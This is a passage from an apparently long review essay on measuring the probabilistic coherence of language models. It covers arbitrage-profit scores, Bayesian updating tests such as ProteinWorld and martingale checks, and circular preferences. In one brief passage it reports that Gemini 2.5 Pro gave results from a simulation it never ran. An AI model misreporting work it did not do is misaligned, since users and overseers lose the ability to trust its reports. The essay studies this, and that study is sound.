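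2. Ask the model for the probability of each event, normally in a fresh session, and treat each answer as the price of a unit bet.
3. Find the bets with the largest guaranteed profit. This is a linear programme, a standard kind of problem in which a computer chooses quantities to maximize a total within fixed limits.
4. Report the profit per unit staked, so that buying more tickets can't raise the score.

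The result is the arbitrage profit:

arbitrage profit = the maximum, over all stakes b, of the minimum, over all cases w, of Σ bᵢ × (wᵢ − pᵢ).

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and wᵢ is 1 if the event happens in case w and 0 if it doesn't. The stake bᵢ is the number of tickets the bettor buys on the event, and is negative if the bettor sells tickets. The absolute values of the stakes can add up to at most 1. The bettor looks for the stakes that give the highest profit in the worst case.

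In one unusually incoherent set of answers, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a share would fall by less than one standard deviation (A), 0.3833 that it would rise by less than one (B), and 0.8167 to "A or B". The bettor buys a third of a ticket on A and a third of a ticket on B from the model, and sells it a third of a ticket on "A or B". The payouts cancel, so the bettor keeps

(0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833) / 3 = 0.0111.

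### Why the profit is also a distance

The arbitrage profit equals the largest change to any single answer needed to reach the nearest coherent set, as on Dragonevskiy's scale for bounded traders. In the example, the nearest coherent answers are 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056 (apart from rounding), and each differs from the model's answer by 0.0111.

The guaranteed profit can't be larger than this distance. Suppose some coherent set of credences differs from the model's answers by at most d on every question. The bettor's expected profit under those credences is then at most d per unit staked. A guaranteed profit can't exceed an expected one, so no bettor can guarantee more than d per unit staked.

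We can use a game to show that the bettor can always get this much. The bettor chooses stakes, and an opponent chooses coherent credences to minimize the bettor's expected gain. By the minimax theorem, the expected gain under best play is the same whoever moves first. If the opponent moves first, the bettor puts the whole stake on the answer that differs most from the opponent's credence and expects to gain that difference. The opponent therefore does best by choosing the coherent credences nearest to the model's answers, and the bettor's expected gain is the distance between them.

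If the score is a profit of 0.011, at least one answer has to change by 0.011 to make the set coherent, and none has to change by more. The score assumes the package principle, which is reasonable when one company pays for the losses of every session.

### Why single checks can miss a conflict

Earlier tests looked at one rule of probability at a time. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, including

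P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

The models' errors followed a pattern also seen in experiments on people. Sums with as many positive as negative terms were near zero, while sums with extra positive terms were too high. Larger models erred less, but none was fully coherent.

One explanation is that each answer mixes a coherent estimate with a pull towards 0.5. Suppose a model's answer is always 0.8 times its underlying estimate, plus 0.1. If the estimates are 0.3 for A, 0.2 for "B and not A" and 0.5 for "A or B", the answers are 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50. The first two should add up to the third, but they exceed it by 0.10. The same model would answer 0.34 for A and 0.66 for not-A, which add up to 1 as they should. A tester who checked only negations would therefore miss the incoherence, though a bettor could exploit it with three tickets and make 0.10 / 3 = 0.033 per unit staked.

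In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied ten checks to forecasts of real events. Their bettor trades with a market maker whose prices follow a logarithmic rule, so conflicts near 0 or 1 count for more. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 to a question and its negation score about 0.01, while answers of 0.89 and 0.01 score 0.057. Andrews and Sarkar's measure gives both pairs 0.05, because each pair's sum is 0.1 away from 1. The logarithmic version is better if the difference between 1% and 10% matters to the user.

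The checks also differed in how well they predicted accuracy. On questions from forecasting sites, violations of the rule that P(A) times P(B given A) equals P(A and B) had a correlation of 0.92 with forecast error across models. For violations of the negation check, the correlation was 0.60 on those questions but −0.36 on questions generated from news articles.

Paleka and colleagues then built a forecaster that asks a model related questions, finds the nearest consistent answers and returns the repaired answer to the original question. It became more consistent on the checks used for the repair, but it didn't reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. This is compatible with the theorem that every incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent alternative with a lower total penalty, because the theorem covers only the total. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to both A and not-A, and the repair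 changes both to 0.5. If A is true, the total Brier penalty falls from 0.52 to 0.50, but a forecaster that returns only the answer on A does worse, because the penalty on that answer rises from 0.16 to 0.25.

### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

The linear programme checks every relation among the chosen events at once. Andrews and Sarkar asked models for 365,100 probabilities covering 100 stock-days, each of which is one company's share on one date. They gave the models the share's previous 60 daily returns but normally not the company's name. They divided the next day's return into four ranges, which combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. With only four ranges, the programme can check coherence completely.

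The mean arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models, even though they included newer ones such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Andrews and Sarkar had chosen it for their detailed experiments because it looked coherent in early trials. Even so, a bettor could guarantee a profit of at least 0.001 per unit staked on 48 of its 100 stock-days, and at least 0.01 on six. Random variation explains little of this incoherence, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five runs.

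Models with more coherent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation between arbitrage profit and forecast error was 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But profit varied about a hundredfold, while the average Brier penalty per event only ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. Paleka and colleagues found a similar link and attribute part of it to better models being better at both tasks. Their failed repair supports that explanation, since it made a model more consistent but not more accurate. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that anything has penalized these models for being exploitable.

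Coherence also depended on what else was in the question. For GPT-OSS-120B, Andrews and Sarkar found that:

- Adding questions about two shares together, such as whether both would fall sharply, raised the profit by 0.0024. Richer logical links raised it even when the number of questions stayed the same.
- Irrelevant remarks could raise it tenfold. Examples include "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way".
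- Listing how often past returns fell in each range lowered it, but telling the model to count them itself and start from those frequencies raised it substantially. Adding a news headline about the company also raised it.
- Asking all 14 questions at once reduced it almost to zero.

The last result suggests that the model can give consistent answers when it has all the questions. The effect of the remarks is more worrying for an operator, because two users who ask related questions may mention different things.

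### The same questions in separate conversations

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested the effect of separate conversations, using questions about world events based on ForecastBench, a public set of forecasting questions. They used ten scenarios for each of three rules: the probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1, an event should be at least as likely as any event that implies it, and rewording a question shouldn't change the answer. When they asked each question in a new conversation, violations appeared in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. The table gives three examples from Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the arbitrage profit calculated from its answers.

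| First question | Answer | Second question | Answer | Profit per unit staked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026? | 35% | Will it not do so? | 88% | 0.115 |
| Will Russia control at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026? | 60% | At least 75%? | 80% | 0.10 |
| Will direct conflict between India and Pakistan cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? | 3% | Will the death toll reach four figures? | 10% | 0.035 |

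When the earlier questions and answers stayed in the same conversation, violations fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B, a smaller Google model. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply elementary rules of probability but do not keep one set of beliefs across conversations.

A model may need only arithmetic to be coherent within a conversation. After answering 35% for a blockade, it can subtract this from 100% and answer 65% for no blockade. If somebody else asks about no blockade first, the model may answer 88%, and then 12% for a blockade. Each conversation is coherent, but a bettor with access to both can buy a ticket on a blockade for 0.12 and sell it for 0.35.

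The violation rates measure how often the models broke a rule, not how badly. Filbry and colleagues chose not to measure the size of violations because a bettor can multiply any sure profit by raising the stakes. Dividing the profit by the amount staked solves that problem. Without a measure of size, answers that add up to 101% count the same as answers that add up to 123%. Rates above one half are compatible with many small violations, because the models sampled their answers with some randomness and each scenario on nested events had six answers, which made 15 pairs that could conflict.

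Separate sessions don't always produce large conflicts. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven newer models short sets of records and asked every question in a separate session. In one example, three news sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the prompt describes how reliable each has been. The correct probability of closure is 0.307. One can also reach it by considering whether one of the sources, a newspaper, is careful or careless:

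0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

The first number in each product is the probability that the newspaper is of that kind, and the second is the probability of closure if it is. Potash asked the models for all five probabilities and compared the overall probability of closure they gave directly with the one implied by the other four. On average, the two differed by 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. For all seven models, the probabilities of alternatives added up to nearly 1.

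The prompts in this test contained all the relevant evidence, so a capable model could work out matching answers each time. Filbry and colleagues gave their models a bare question about world politics, which leaves much more room for a new judgment in each conversation. They also used older models, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the models and how much from the questions. But Potash's results do suggest that the evidence in the prompt matters. When the records gave every number, the models were almost perfectly coherent on the simpler problems. They were less coherent when the prompt used words such as "usually", especially in problems that linked several claims.

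Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate unstable answers from lasting conflicts. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 had the same average gap. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini's gaps more often stayed on one side of zero, so averaging wouldn't remove them. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, so longer reasoning didn't seem to help.

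### Training a model against a bettor

Dragonevskiy measured how exploitable some small models were, then tested whether training can remove the conflicts. Within a single question format, most of the models' answers were close to coherent. But a bettor who asked for the same claim's price in Russian and in English could guarantee a profit averaging 0.15 per unit staked against a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 0.064 against one with 7 billion. The larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities but very inconsistent about mountain heights and river lengths.

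The first training experiment penalized the 1.5-billion-parameter model by the maximum profit a bettor could make by combining two tickets. The bettor could trade on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in both formats. After 1,000 training steps, the typical profit from a claim and its negation was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for a model trained on the same facts without the bettor. However, half of the runs produced coherent but useless probabilities. Some gave every claim a probability close to 0.5, and others gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with one another but had little to do with the truth.

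Dragonevskiy then added a Brier penalty on claims with known answers. This kept eight out of ten runs stable and lowered the profit between formats from 0.116 to 0.041. Accuracy on new facts was 85%, compared with 83% without the bettor. The models also became more coherent on three-ticket bets about comparisons, such as "A is higher than B, and B is higher than C", even though the bettor had never used these bets in training.

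To find out which penalty was responsible, Dragonevskiy trained more models with the Brier penalty but no bettor. The typical profit on negations fell to 0.118, less than half the level without either penalty, but the profit between formats didn't fall. Penalizing the conflict between formats directly did reduce it. The full method also worked on Phi-3.5, a model from another family, but one of four runs on the 7-billion-parameter model collapsed, which Dragonevskiy fixed by adjusting the settings.

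These experiments support the claim that a system that regularly loses to a bettor can learn to stop losing, which is one part of the argument that exploitation makes agents coherent. But Dragonevskiy had to build that bettor, and a model can't learn which claims are true from a bettor who only exploits contradictions.

### What the score leaves out

A model that is certain of everything can be coherent without being accurate, and some of the untrained models that Dragonevskiy measured came close to this. Within one format, Qwen2.5-7B had a median arbitrage profit of only 0.0001, but its answers were close to 0 or 1 on almost every kind of question. SmolLM3, which is about half the size, was more reasonable because it was confident mainly about real things and much less confident about invented ones. Testers should therefore report accuracy and confidence alongside arbitrage profit, and include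 some questions whose answers nobody could know.

Rounding can make a coherent model look incoherent. The profit equals a distance, so rounding can add at most half a rounding step to it. That is 0.00005 for the four decimal places that Andrews and Sarkar requested, 0.005 for whole percentages, and 0.025 for percentages rounded to the nearest five. A model whose underlying estimates are coherent could therefore score worse than GPT-OSS-120B if it answered in whole percentages.

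The score also depends on which events the tester chooses. Adding events can raise the profit but never lower it, so scores from two studies with different events aren't directly comparable. The tester must also get the logical relations between events right, which is hard in ordinary language. In one pair of questions, Filbry and colleagues ask whether Elon Musk will "be removed" as head of Tesla before 2027 and whether he will still hold the post on January 1. He could resign, so the two probabilities may reasonably add up to less than 1. In another pair, they treat courts "blocking" a rule and "striking it down" as the same event. Qwen 2.5 gave these 70% and 60%, which is sensible if a court may suspend a rule without striking it down.

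A model's answers may differ from the estimates that guide its choices, and researchers can also misread the answers. Dragonevskiy took each credence from the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply and had to discard one run because the label of an answer option matched the start of the Russian word for "true".

### How much incoherence costs

The direct loss is small for the most coherent models. A profit of 0.002 per unit staked is $2 on tickets that pay $1,000, far less than an ordinary forecasting error can cost. Mistral Small 3.2, with a score of 0.199, would have a more serious loss of $199.

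The effect on accuracy is smaller still. Moving to the nearest coherent forecasts improves the total Brier score by at least the sum of the squared changes. If no answer has to change by more than 0.002, this guaranteed improvement is at most 0.000004 per event, compared with an average Brier penalty of about 0.2. For Mistral Small 3.2, the guaranteed improvement is at least 0.003 per event, or about a seventh of the gap between the most and least accurate models in the study.

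Some incoherence evidently doesn't stop the best AI systems from forecasting as well as skilled people, who are incoherent too. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). In a separate comparison, Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, writes that forecasting agents now understand that probabilities add up to 100%. The contest results don't include the profit an arbitrageur could make from each entrant's forecasts, so they don't show how coherent the winners were.

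Incoherence can do more harm when someone bases a decision on one of several conflicting answers. Suppose a shipping company would lose $10 million in a blockade of Taiwan and can insure against it for $2 million. If an employee asks Gemini whether there will be a blockade, its answer of 35% implies an expected loss of $3.5 million, so the company should buy the insurance. If the employee asks whether there will be no blockade, its answer of 88% implies a 12% chance of a blockade and an expected loss of $1.2 million, so the company should decline. Whether the company buys insurance then depends on how the employee words the question, even though nobody is betting against the model.

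## Test whether a model revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule

A model can give coherent probabilities both before and after it reads some evidence and still revise them badly. Arbitrage profit doesn't detect this, because it is calculated from answers based on the same evidence. To find out whether a model follows Bayes' rule, a tester has to supply new evidence and compare the revised probability with a standard. Researchers have used three standards, two of which involve likelihoods. The likelihood of some evidence is its probability if a given hypothesis is true.

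| Standard for the revision | What the test needs | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own prior and likelihoods | Those numbers, preferably from separate sessions | Whether the numbers are accurate |
| The model's present prediction, which later ones should match on average | Many continuations generated by the model | Whether the model learns the right amount from evidence |
| The correct posterior | A problem with a known solution | Whether the model updates this way elsewhere |

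### The model's own prior and likelihoods

For two rival hypotheses c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, conditionalization implies

P(c₁ given x) / P(c₂ given x) = [P(x given c₁) / P(x given c₂)] × [P(c₁) / P(c₂)].

The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, turn this into a score by taking logarithms:

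expected update = log [P(x given c₁) / P(x given c₂)]

observed update = log [P(c₁ given x) / P(c₂ given x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed updates across many cases. In one case, the hypotheses are that a speaker's favourite author is William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers "social observers". The researchers measured the probability the model gave each name with and without that evidence, and the probability it gave the evidence after each name.

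Every language model automatically conditionalizes on text, but it can still score low on this test. The test compares the model's probabilities for two texts that contain the same statements in opposite orders, and those probabilities don't have to agree.

Imran and colleagues tested models from five families on 6,460 cases. The table gives a smaller and a larger model from each.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope for the larger model |
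|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.6 | 0.48 and 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12 | 0.51 and 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 and 10.3 | 0.59 and 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 and 8.0 | 0.66 and 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 and 14.8 | 0.67 and 0.74 | 0.48 |

Larger models scored higher, with a correlation of 0.906 between the coefficient and the logarithm of model size. But the coefficient doesn't measure how far a model moves. Suppose a model starts at even odds and always makes half the expected update. When the evidence favours Austen by 4 to 1, it moves only to 2 to 1, yet its coefficient is a perfect 1. The slope of the observed updates against the expected ones does measure this, because it would be 1 for an exact Bayesian and 0.5 for this model. Every model that Imran and colleagues tested had a slope below 1. They don't know why, though the slope was lower when the model assigned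 the evidence sentence a lower probability.

The trend with size supports the prediction that more capable models will be more Bayesian, but only over a limited range. The models had at most about 15 billion parameters and no training beyond text prediction. In 2023, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found no gain in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suspect this was because the earlier test measured the size of errors, which can penalize models that make more confident predictions.

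In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measure the deviation from Bayes' rule itself, which they call the information processing gap. According to Filbry and colleagues, the method multiplies a model's own priors by its own likelihoods for four fixed hypotheses, then measures how far the model's stated posterior is from the result. Chen and colleagues tried several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some led to nearly Bayesian updates, while with others the models seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb.

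The rules of thumb often gave better results than exact Bayesian updating. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilistic beliefs about the world are wrong. For example, a model might start with a credence of 0.5 in A and treat a positive test as nine times as likely if A is true as if A is false, when the real ratio is three. Bayes' rule applied to the model's own numbers gives 0.9, but the correct ratio gives 0.75. A model that moves to 0.8 breaks the rule but ends up closer to the correct credence. A bettor could exploit that model, but training on accuracy would still favour 0.8 over 0.9.

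Deviating from Bayes' rule doesn't always improve a model's beliefs. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions* (2025) also found large deviations, but the models' priors were often better than their posteriors, even though the posteriors used more information.

An easy test can also make a model look Bayesian. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that the posteriors of GPT-4o and Claude were close to those implied by their own priors and likelihoods. But in one experiment, 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, because the model had assigned the evidence zero probability under one of the hypotheses. Bayes' rule then requires certainty whatever the prior odds were, so these cases barely test whether the model can weigh its prior against the evidence.

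### Whether predictions stay the same on average

The martingale property, the condition that the expected value of a later prediction equals the present one, gives a test that doesn't need stated likelihoods. Suppose a coin could have any bias, with every bias equally likely, and the first toss lands heads. A Bayesian then gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss. If that toss also lands heads, the prediction rises to 3/4, and if it lands tails, the prediction falls to 1/2. The average is

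2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3,

which is the present prediction. This follows from the assumption that the order of the tosses carries no information. Given the first toss, the third is exactly as likely to land heads as the second, and the average of the possible predictions for the third toss is simply the probability that it lands heads.

A tester can therefore show a model some real tosses and have it generate more. The generated tosses contain no evidence about the coin, so on average they shouldn't change the model's prediction.

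Passing this test doesn't make a model Bayesian. A model that always answers 0.5 passes, although it learns nothing. So does a model that moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards each new result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. If it gives heads a probability of p, the next result has an expected value of p, so the expected change in its prediction is zero. But if it starts at 0.5, it will be at 0.495 after heads then tails, and at 0.505 after tails then heads. A Bayesian who knows that the order is irrelevant would give the same answer both times. This condition, called exchangeability, implies the martingale property but isn't implied by it.

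*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) ran the test on models including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one experiment, each model saw 50 coin tosses and generated 25 or 100 more. Most models, though not GPT-4, roughly passed when generating 25 tosses, but failures were more frequent at 100. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed.

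We should expect any imperfect imitation of a Bayesian to fail sometimes on long continuations. If a model has a 1% chance of a slip at each step, it has a 63% chance of at least one slip in 100 steps. Falck and colleagues therefore concentrated on short continuations, and found enough violations there to reject the claim that these models learn from examples in a Bayesian way. In their example, a drug company halfway through a trial has a language model fill in the remaining patients' results, and uses them to decide whether to stop early. If the model violates the property, the estimated effect of the drug can depend on which patient's result it fills in first.

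Random tosses are an unusual task for a language model, so Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, used multiple-choice questions. They told Llama-3.1-8B to answer one question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in its context. The model's own answers add no information about the question, but its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilized. Kim and colleagues point out that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it.

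They suggest that a list of past answers shows the model how uncertain it is, which steadies its later predictions. Putting five independently generated answers into the prompt at the start removed most of the drift, which supports this explanation. They also fine-tuned models with a penalty for drift, which made the early predictions more stable without reducing accuracy.

A bettor who traded before and after drift like this would profit on average, but would not be guaranteed a profit on any one question, because a particular run might drift the other way.

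### The same evidence in a different order

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models fail the exchangeability test and ask how much this increases their log loss. Suppose the Bayesian prediction is 0.7, and a model that sees the same tosses in two orders predicts 0.6 for one and 0.8 for the other. The average of its predictions is 0.7, which matches the Bayesian prediction. They prove that the expected extra log loss from using a single order is the sum of the extra loss of the averaged prediction, which is zero here, and the loss added by not averaging, which is about 0.036 bits per prediction in this example.

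The measured losses were smaller. After 256 observations with two possible outcomes, the extra log loss was 0.020 bits for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and 0.011 bits for one with 14 billion. Both figures include an adjustment that kept every probability above zero. The models' predictions were also closer to a Bayesian's than to a simple count of past frequencies. The difference was largest after very few observations, when a simple count assigns zero probability to any outcome that hasn't happened yet.

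Chlon and colleagues traced the effect of order to the part of a transformer that encodes each token's position. When they trained small transformers without that part, changing the order made almost no difference. Removing it from a full language model would do far more harm than good, because word order usually matters.

This is a good defence of the models as predictors, but a bettor can still exploit them. In the example with predictions of 0.6 and 0.8, a bettor who chooses the order can make a guaranteed profit of 0.2, just as with formal and casual wordings of one claim. An operator can prevent this by averaging the model's answers over several orders, which means running the model several times.

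### Problems with a known answer

Filbry and colleagues, whose betting questions exposed conflicts between conversations, also tested how models revise their beliefs, using a set of invented worlds called ProteinWorld. Each world has eight kinds of protein and six laboratory experiments. The prompt gives the model prior probabilities, the distribution of each protein's attributes and how each experiment depends on those attributes. The model chooses an experiment, sees the result, states a new probability for every protein and repeats this up to six times. The proteins are invented, so the model can't know the answers from its training data. A program can calculate the correct posterior.

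They also used the game of 20 Questions with 40 target animals. The reference posterior in this game comes from the model's own estimates of how well each answer fits each animal, because nobody knows the correct probability of a "yes" for every possible question about every animal. The game therefore tests whether the model's updates are consistent with its own likelihoods, whereas only ProteinWorld tests whether the model reaches an independently correct posterior.

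Without reasoning, all five models that Filbry and colleagues tested did badly on both tasks. By the end, each gave the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower, on average, than a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments or questions.

A smaller world with four proteins shows what went wrong. The model, Gemma 4 31B, started with equal probabilities for the four. A measurement of −1.4657 is about 29 times more likely for a protein called Xylocorein than for one called Nebulase, and it practically rules out the other two.

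| Protein | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xylocorein | 0.643 | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| Nebulase | 0.357 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| The other two | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Without reasoning, the model put the proteins in the right order but moved the odds to less than 2 to 1. With reasoning, it wrote out the formula for each likelihood, did the arithmetic and got the exact answer. Across the simple version of ProteinWorld, reasoning models stayed very close to the correct posterior however many experiments they had seen, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the Bayesian program did. On 20 Questions, it was mostly consistent for up to ten questions. In the remaining ProteinWorld mistakes, the model either made an arithmetic error or ran out of room to finish. The models also often wasted thousands of tokens rechecking a correct answer.

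In the hard version, the attributes depend on one another in ways that rule out an exact formula, so the posterior has to be estimated by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly, including the need for a simulation, but then reported results from one it had never run. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it used rough approximations. The table gives its answers for one small world after two experiments.

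| Protein | Correct | Reasoning and code | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 37% | 10% | 55% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 27% | 85% | 0% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 21% | 1% | 45% |
| Luminase | 16% | 15% | 4% | 0% |

The zeros are especially harmful because, under Bayes' rule, no later evidence can raise a probability of 0. Once the model could run Python, it wrote a correct simulation with a million samples per protein. The small remaining differences are about what one would expect from random sampling, which the reference answer also uses.

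These results show that a model can carry out Bayesian updating very accurately when it has a full description of the problem, including the likelihoods, which most real tasks don't provide. The results don't show that the model's ordinary credences obey Bayes' rule, since a person with poor intuitions about probability could get the same answers with the same program.

### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian

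Developers can also train a model to update by Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which an assistant recommends one of three flights to a user in each of five rounds. The assistant doesn't know how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time, but after each round it sees which flight the user preferred. A Bayesian program assigns a probability to every possible set of preferences, updates these probabilities after each choice and recommends the flight with the highest expected utility.

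*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compares two copies of the language model Gemma 2 9B, one trained on the Bayesian program's recommendations and the other on the flights that users actually preferred. The copy trained on the recommendations agreed with the program 84% of the time, and the copy trained on users' preferences agreed 69% of the time. The original model's agreement was close to the 33% expected from guessing.

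The Bayesian program is sometimes wrong, but it was more useful as a teacher than the right answers because its recommendations depend only on the evidence so far. In the first round, the right answer depends on preferences that the assistant can't know yet, so it looks partly random and is harder to learn from. The comparison also favours the first copy, because it measures agreement with that copy's own teacher.

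Tsvilodub and colleagues then looked for the updating inside the models. They trained simple classifiers to read the user's likely preferences from each model's internal activity. The classifiers were more accurate for the copy with the Bayesian teacher. The researchers then altered the activity to represent different preferences. The recommendations of the copy with the Bayesian teacher usually changed when the new preferences favored a different option, with a balanced accuracy of 0.77. The copy trained on true answers scored 0.52, close to chance.

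Finally, they fed the preferences they had read from each model into the formula for expected utility. Agreement with the Bayesian program rose by only 2 percentage points for the copy with the Bayesian teacher, but by 9 points for the other copy, so that copy had evidently stored information it wasn't using. Imitation therefore gave the first copy both better beliefs and a better way of acting on them, at least in this task. It still disagreed with the program about one time in six.

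### Updating when nobody asks for it

Most of these tests tell the model what to estimate. In ordinary use, a model may read evidence in the middle of a long job and never state a probability. The test results may not carry over to that setting, because the gap between Filbry and colleagues' results with and without reasoning suggests that accurate updating depends on the model doing the calculation explicitly. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) similarly finds that reasoning brings models' inferences closer to people's, but only partly closes the gap between how models and people choose what information to gather.

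The available evidence on unprompted updating is mixed:

- *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient to games with hidden information. In early rounds, beliefs read from the models' internal activity followed Bayes' rule much better than the beliefs they stated. Over longer games, the updating got worse.
- *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) infers beliefs from models' written reasoning and from the experiments they propose. The models overreacted to new data, and seemed to overwrite most of their prior beliefs at the first step.
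- Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, found that larger models were better at inferring a hidden cause from accumulating evidence, but that this didn't reliably improve their predictions about what the cause would produce.

Models overreacted in laboratory planning, but Imran and colleagues found that models updated too little. The direction of the error depends on the task and on how the tester measures the model's belief.

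A model's stated beliefs may differ from the ones it acts on. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions*, models often bet on prediction-market questions in the opposite direction from what their stated probabilities implied. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) finds that models' decisions use information that their stated beliefs leave out. A bettor trades at the prices a model will accept, so a test of the model's statements may miss a weakness or report one that nobody can exploit.

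A tester can check whether a model updates unprompted by giving it a decision that depends on its posterior. Suppose earlier questions have established that the model has a credence of 0.5 in E and 0.8 in A given E. The tester gives it a routine purchasing job in which insurance that pays 1 if A happens costs 0.7, and includes E as one line in a long, reliable report. If the model maximizes expected value and has updated by Bayes' rule, it should buy the insurance. If its credence in A has reached only 0.6, it should decline. By repeating the job at different prices, the tester could find roughly the price at which the model stops buying, without asking it for a probability.

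### Whether exploiters had anything to do with it

Bettors and other exploiters did not cause any of the Bayesian behaviour in these experiments. The models that Imran and colleagues tested had only learned to predict text, which can reward Bayesian predictions by itself. The flight assistant copied a Bayesian program. In ProteinWorld, the gains came from written calculation and a programming tool, and a model could learn to use both from tasks where nobody tries to exploit it.

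Kim and colleagues' fine-tuning comes closest, because it penalizes predictable drift that a bettor could profit from. But the researchers calculated the penalty with a formula they chose, not from trades the model lost. Dragonevskiy did train models against a bettor, but that bettor exploited conflicts between probabilities that a model held at one time. It never traded both before and after the model received a piece of evidence.

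There is good evidence that trained models can learn to update by Bayes' rule, but it doesn't support Omohundro's explanation of why they would. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same evidence. One copy would also lose reward to a bettor who trades with it before and after each time it revises its beliefs. If exploitation makes models Bayesian, that copy should revise its beliefs more accurately on subjects the bettor never bet on.

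## Check whether avoiding exploitation requires a utility function

Even if a bettor trained a model to update perfectly, the model could have good credences and still lose money by trading in circles, as Omohundro's traveller does. Writers who expect advanced AI to maximize expected utility therefore need a second claim, that an agent nobody can exploit must choose as if it had a utility function.

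### Paying for what you already had

In an example from Gustafsson, a dean has three contracts for a new professor.

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because in each pair the grander post costs only $500. But they prefer C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up for a title. Starting with A, they pay the dean $20 to swap it for C, $20 to swap C for B, and $20 to swap B for A. They now hold the contract they started with and are $60 poorer.

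These preferences cause trouble because together they form a circle. None of them is a mistake by itself. Yudkowsky begins *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* with the same point about pizza, that somebody who likes onions and somebody who likes pineapple just have different tastes.

A professor who knows the dean's plans can avoid this loss by taking C and stopping there. Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. The professor holds A, and the dean makes up to three offers, stopping as soon as the professor accepts one:

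1. Pay $20 and keep A.
2. Swap A for B, free.
3. Swap A for C, free.

The professor would accept the third offer, since they prefer C to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave them with C, so they would accept it and take B, which they prefer to C. This means that refusing the first offer would leave them with B, while accepting it would give them A minus $20. If they prefer A to B by more than $20, they pay, although they could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. So foresight alone doesn't protect an agent with circular preferences from exploitation.

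### What the utility theorem assumes

An agent without circular preferences may still be far from having a utility function. The standard result on utility functions is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and it has four axioms:

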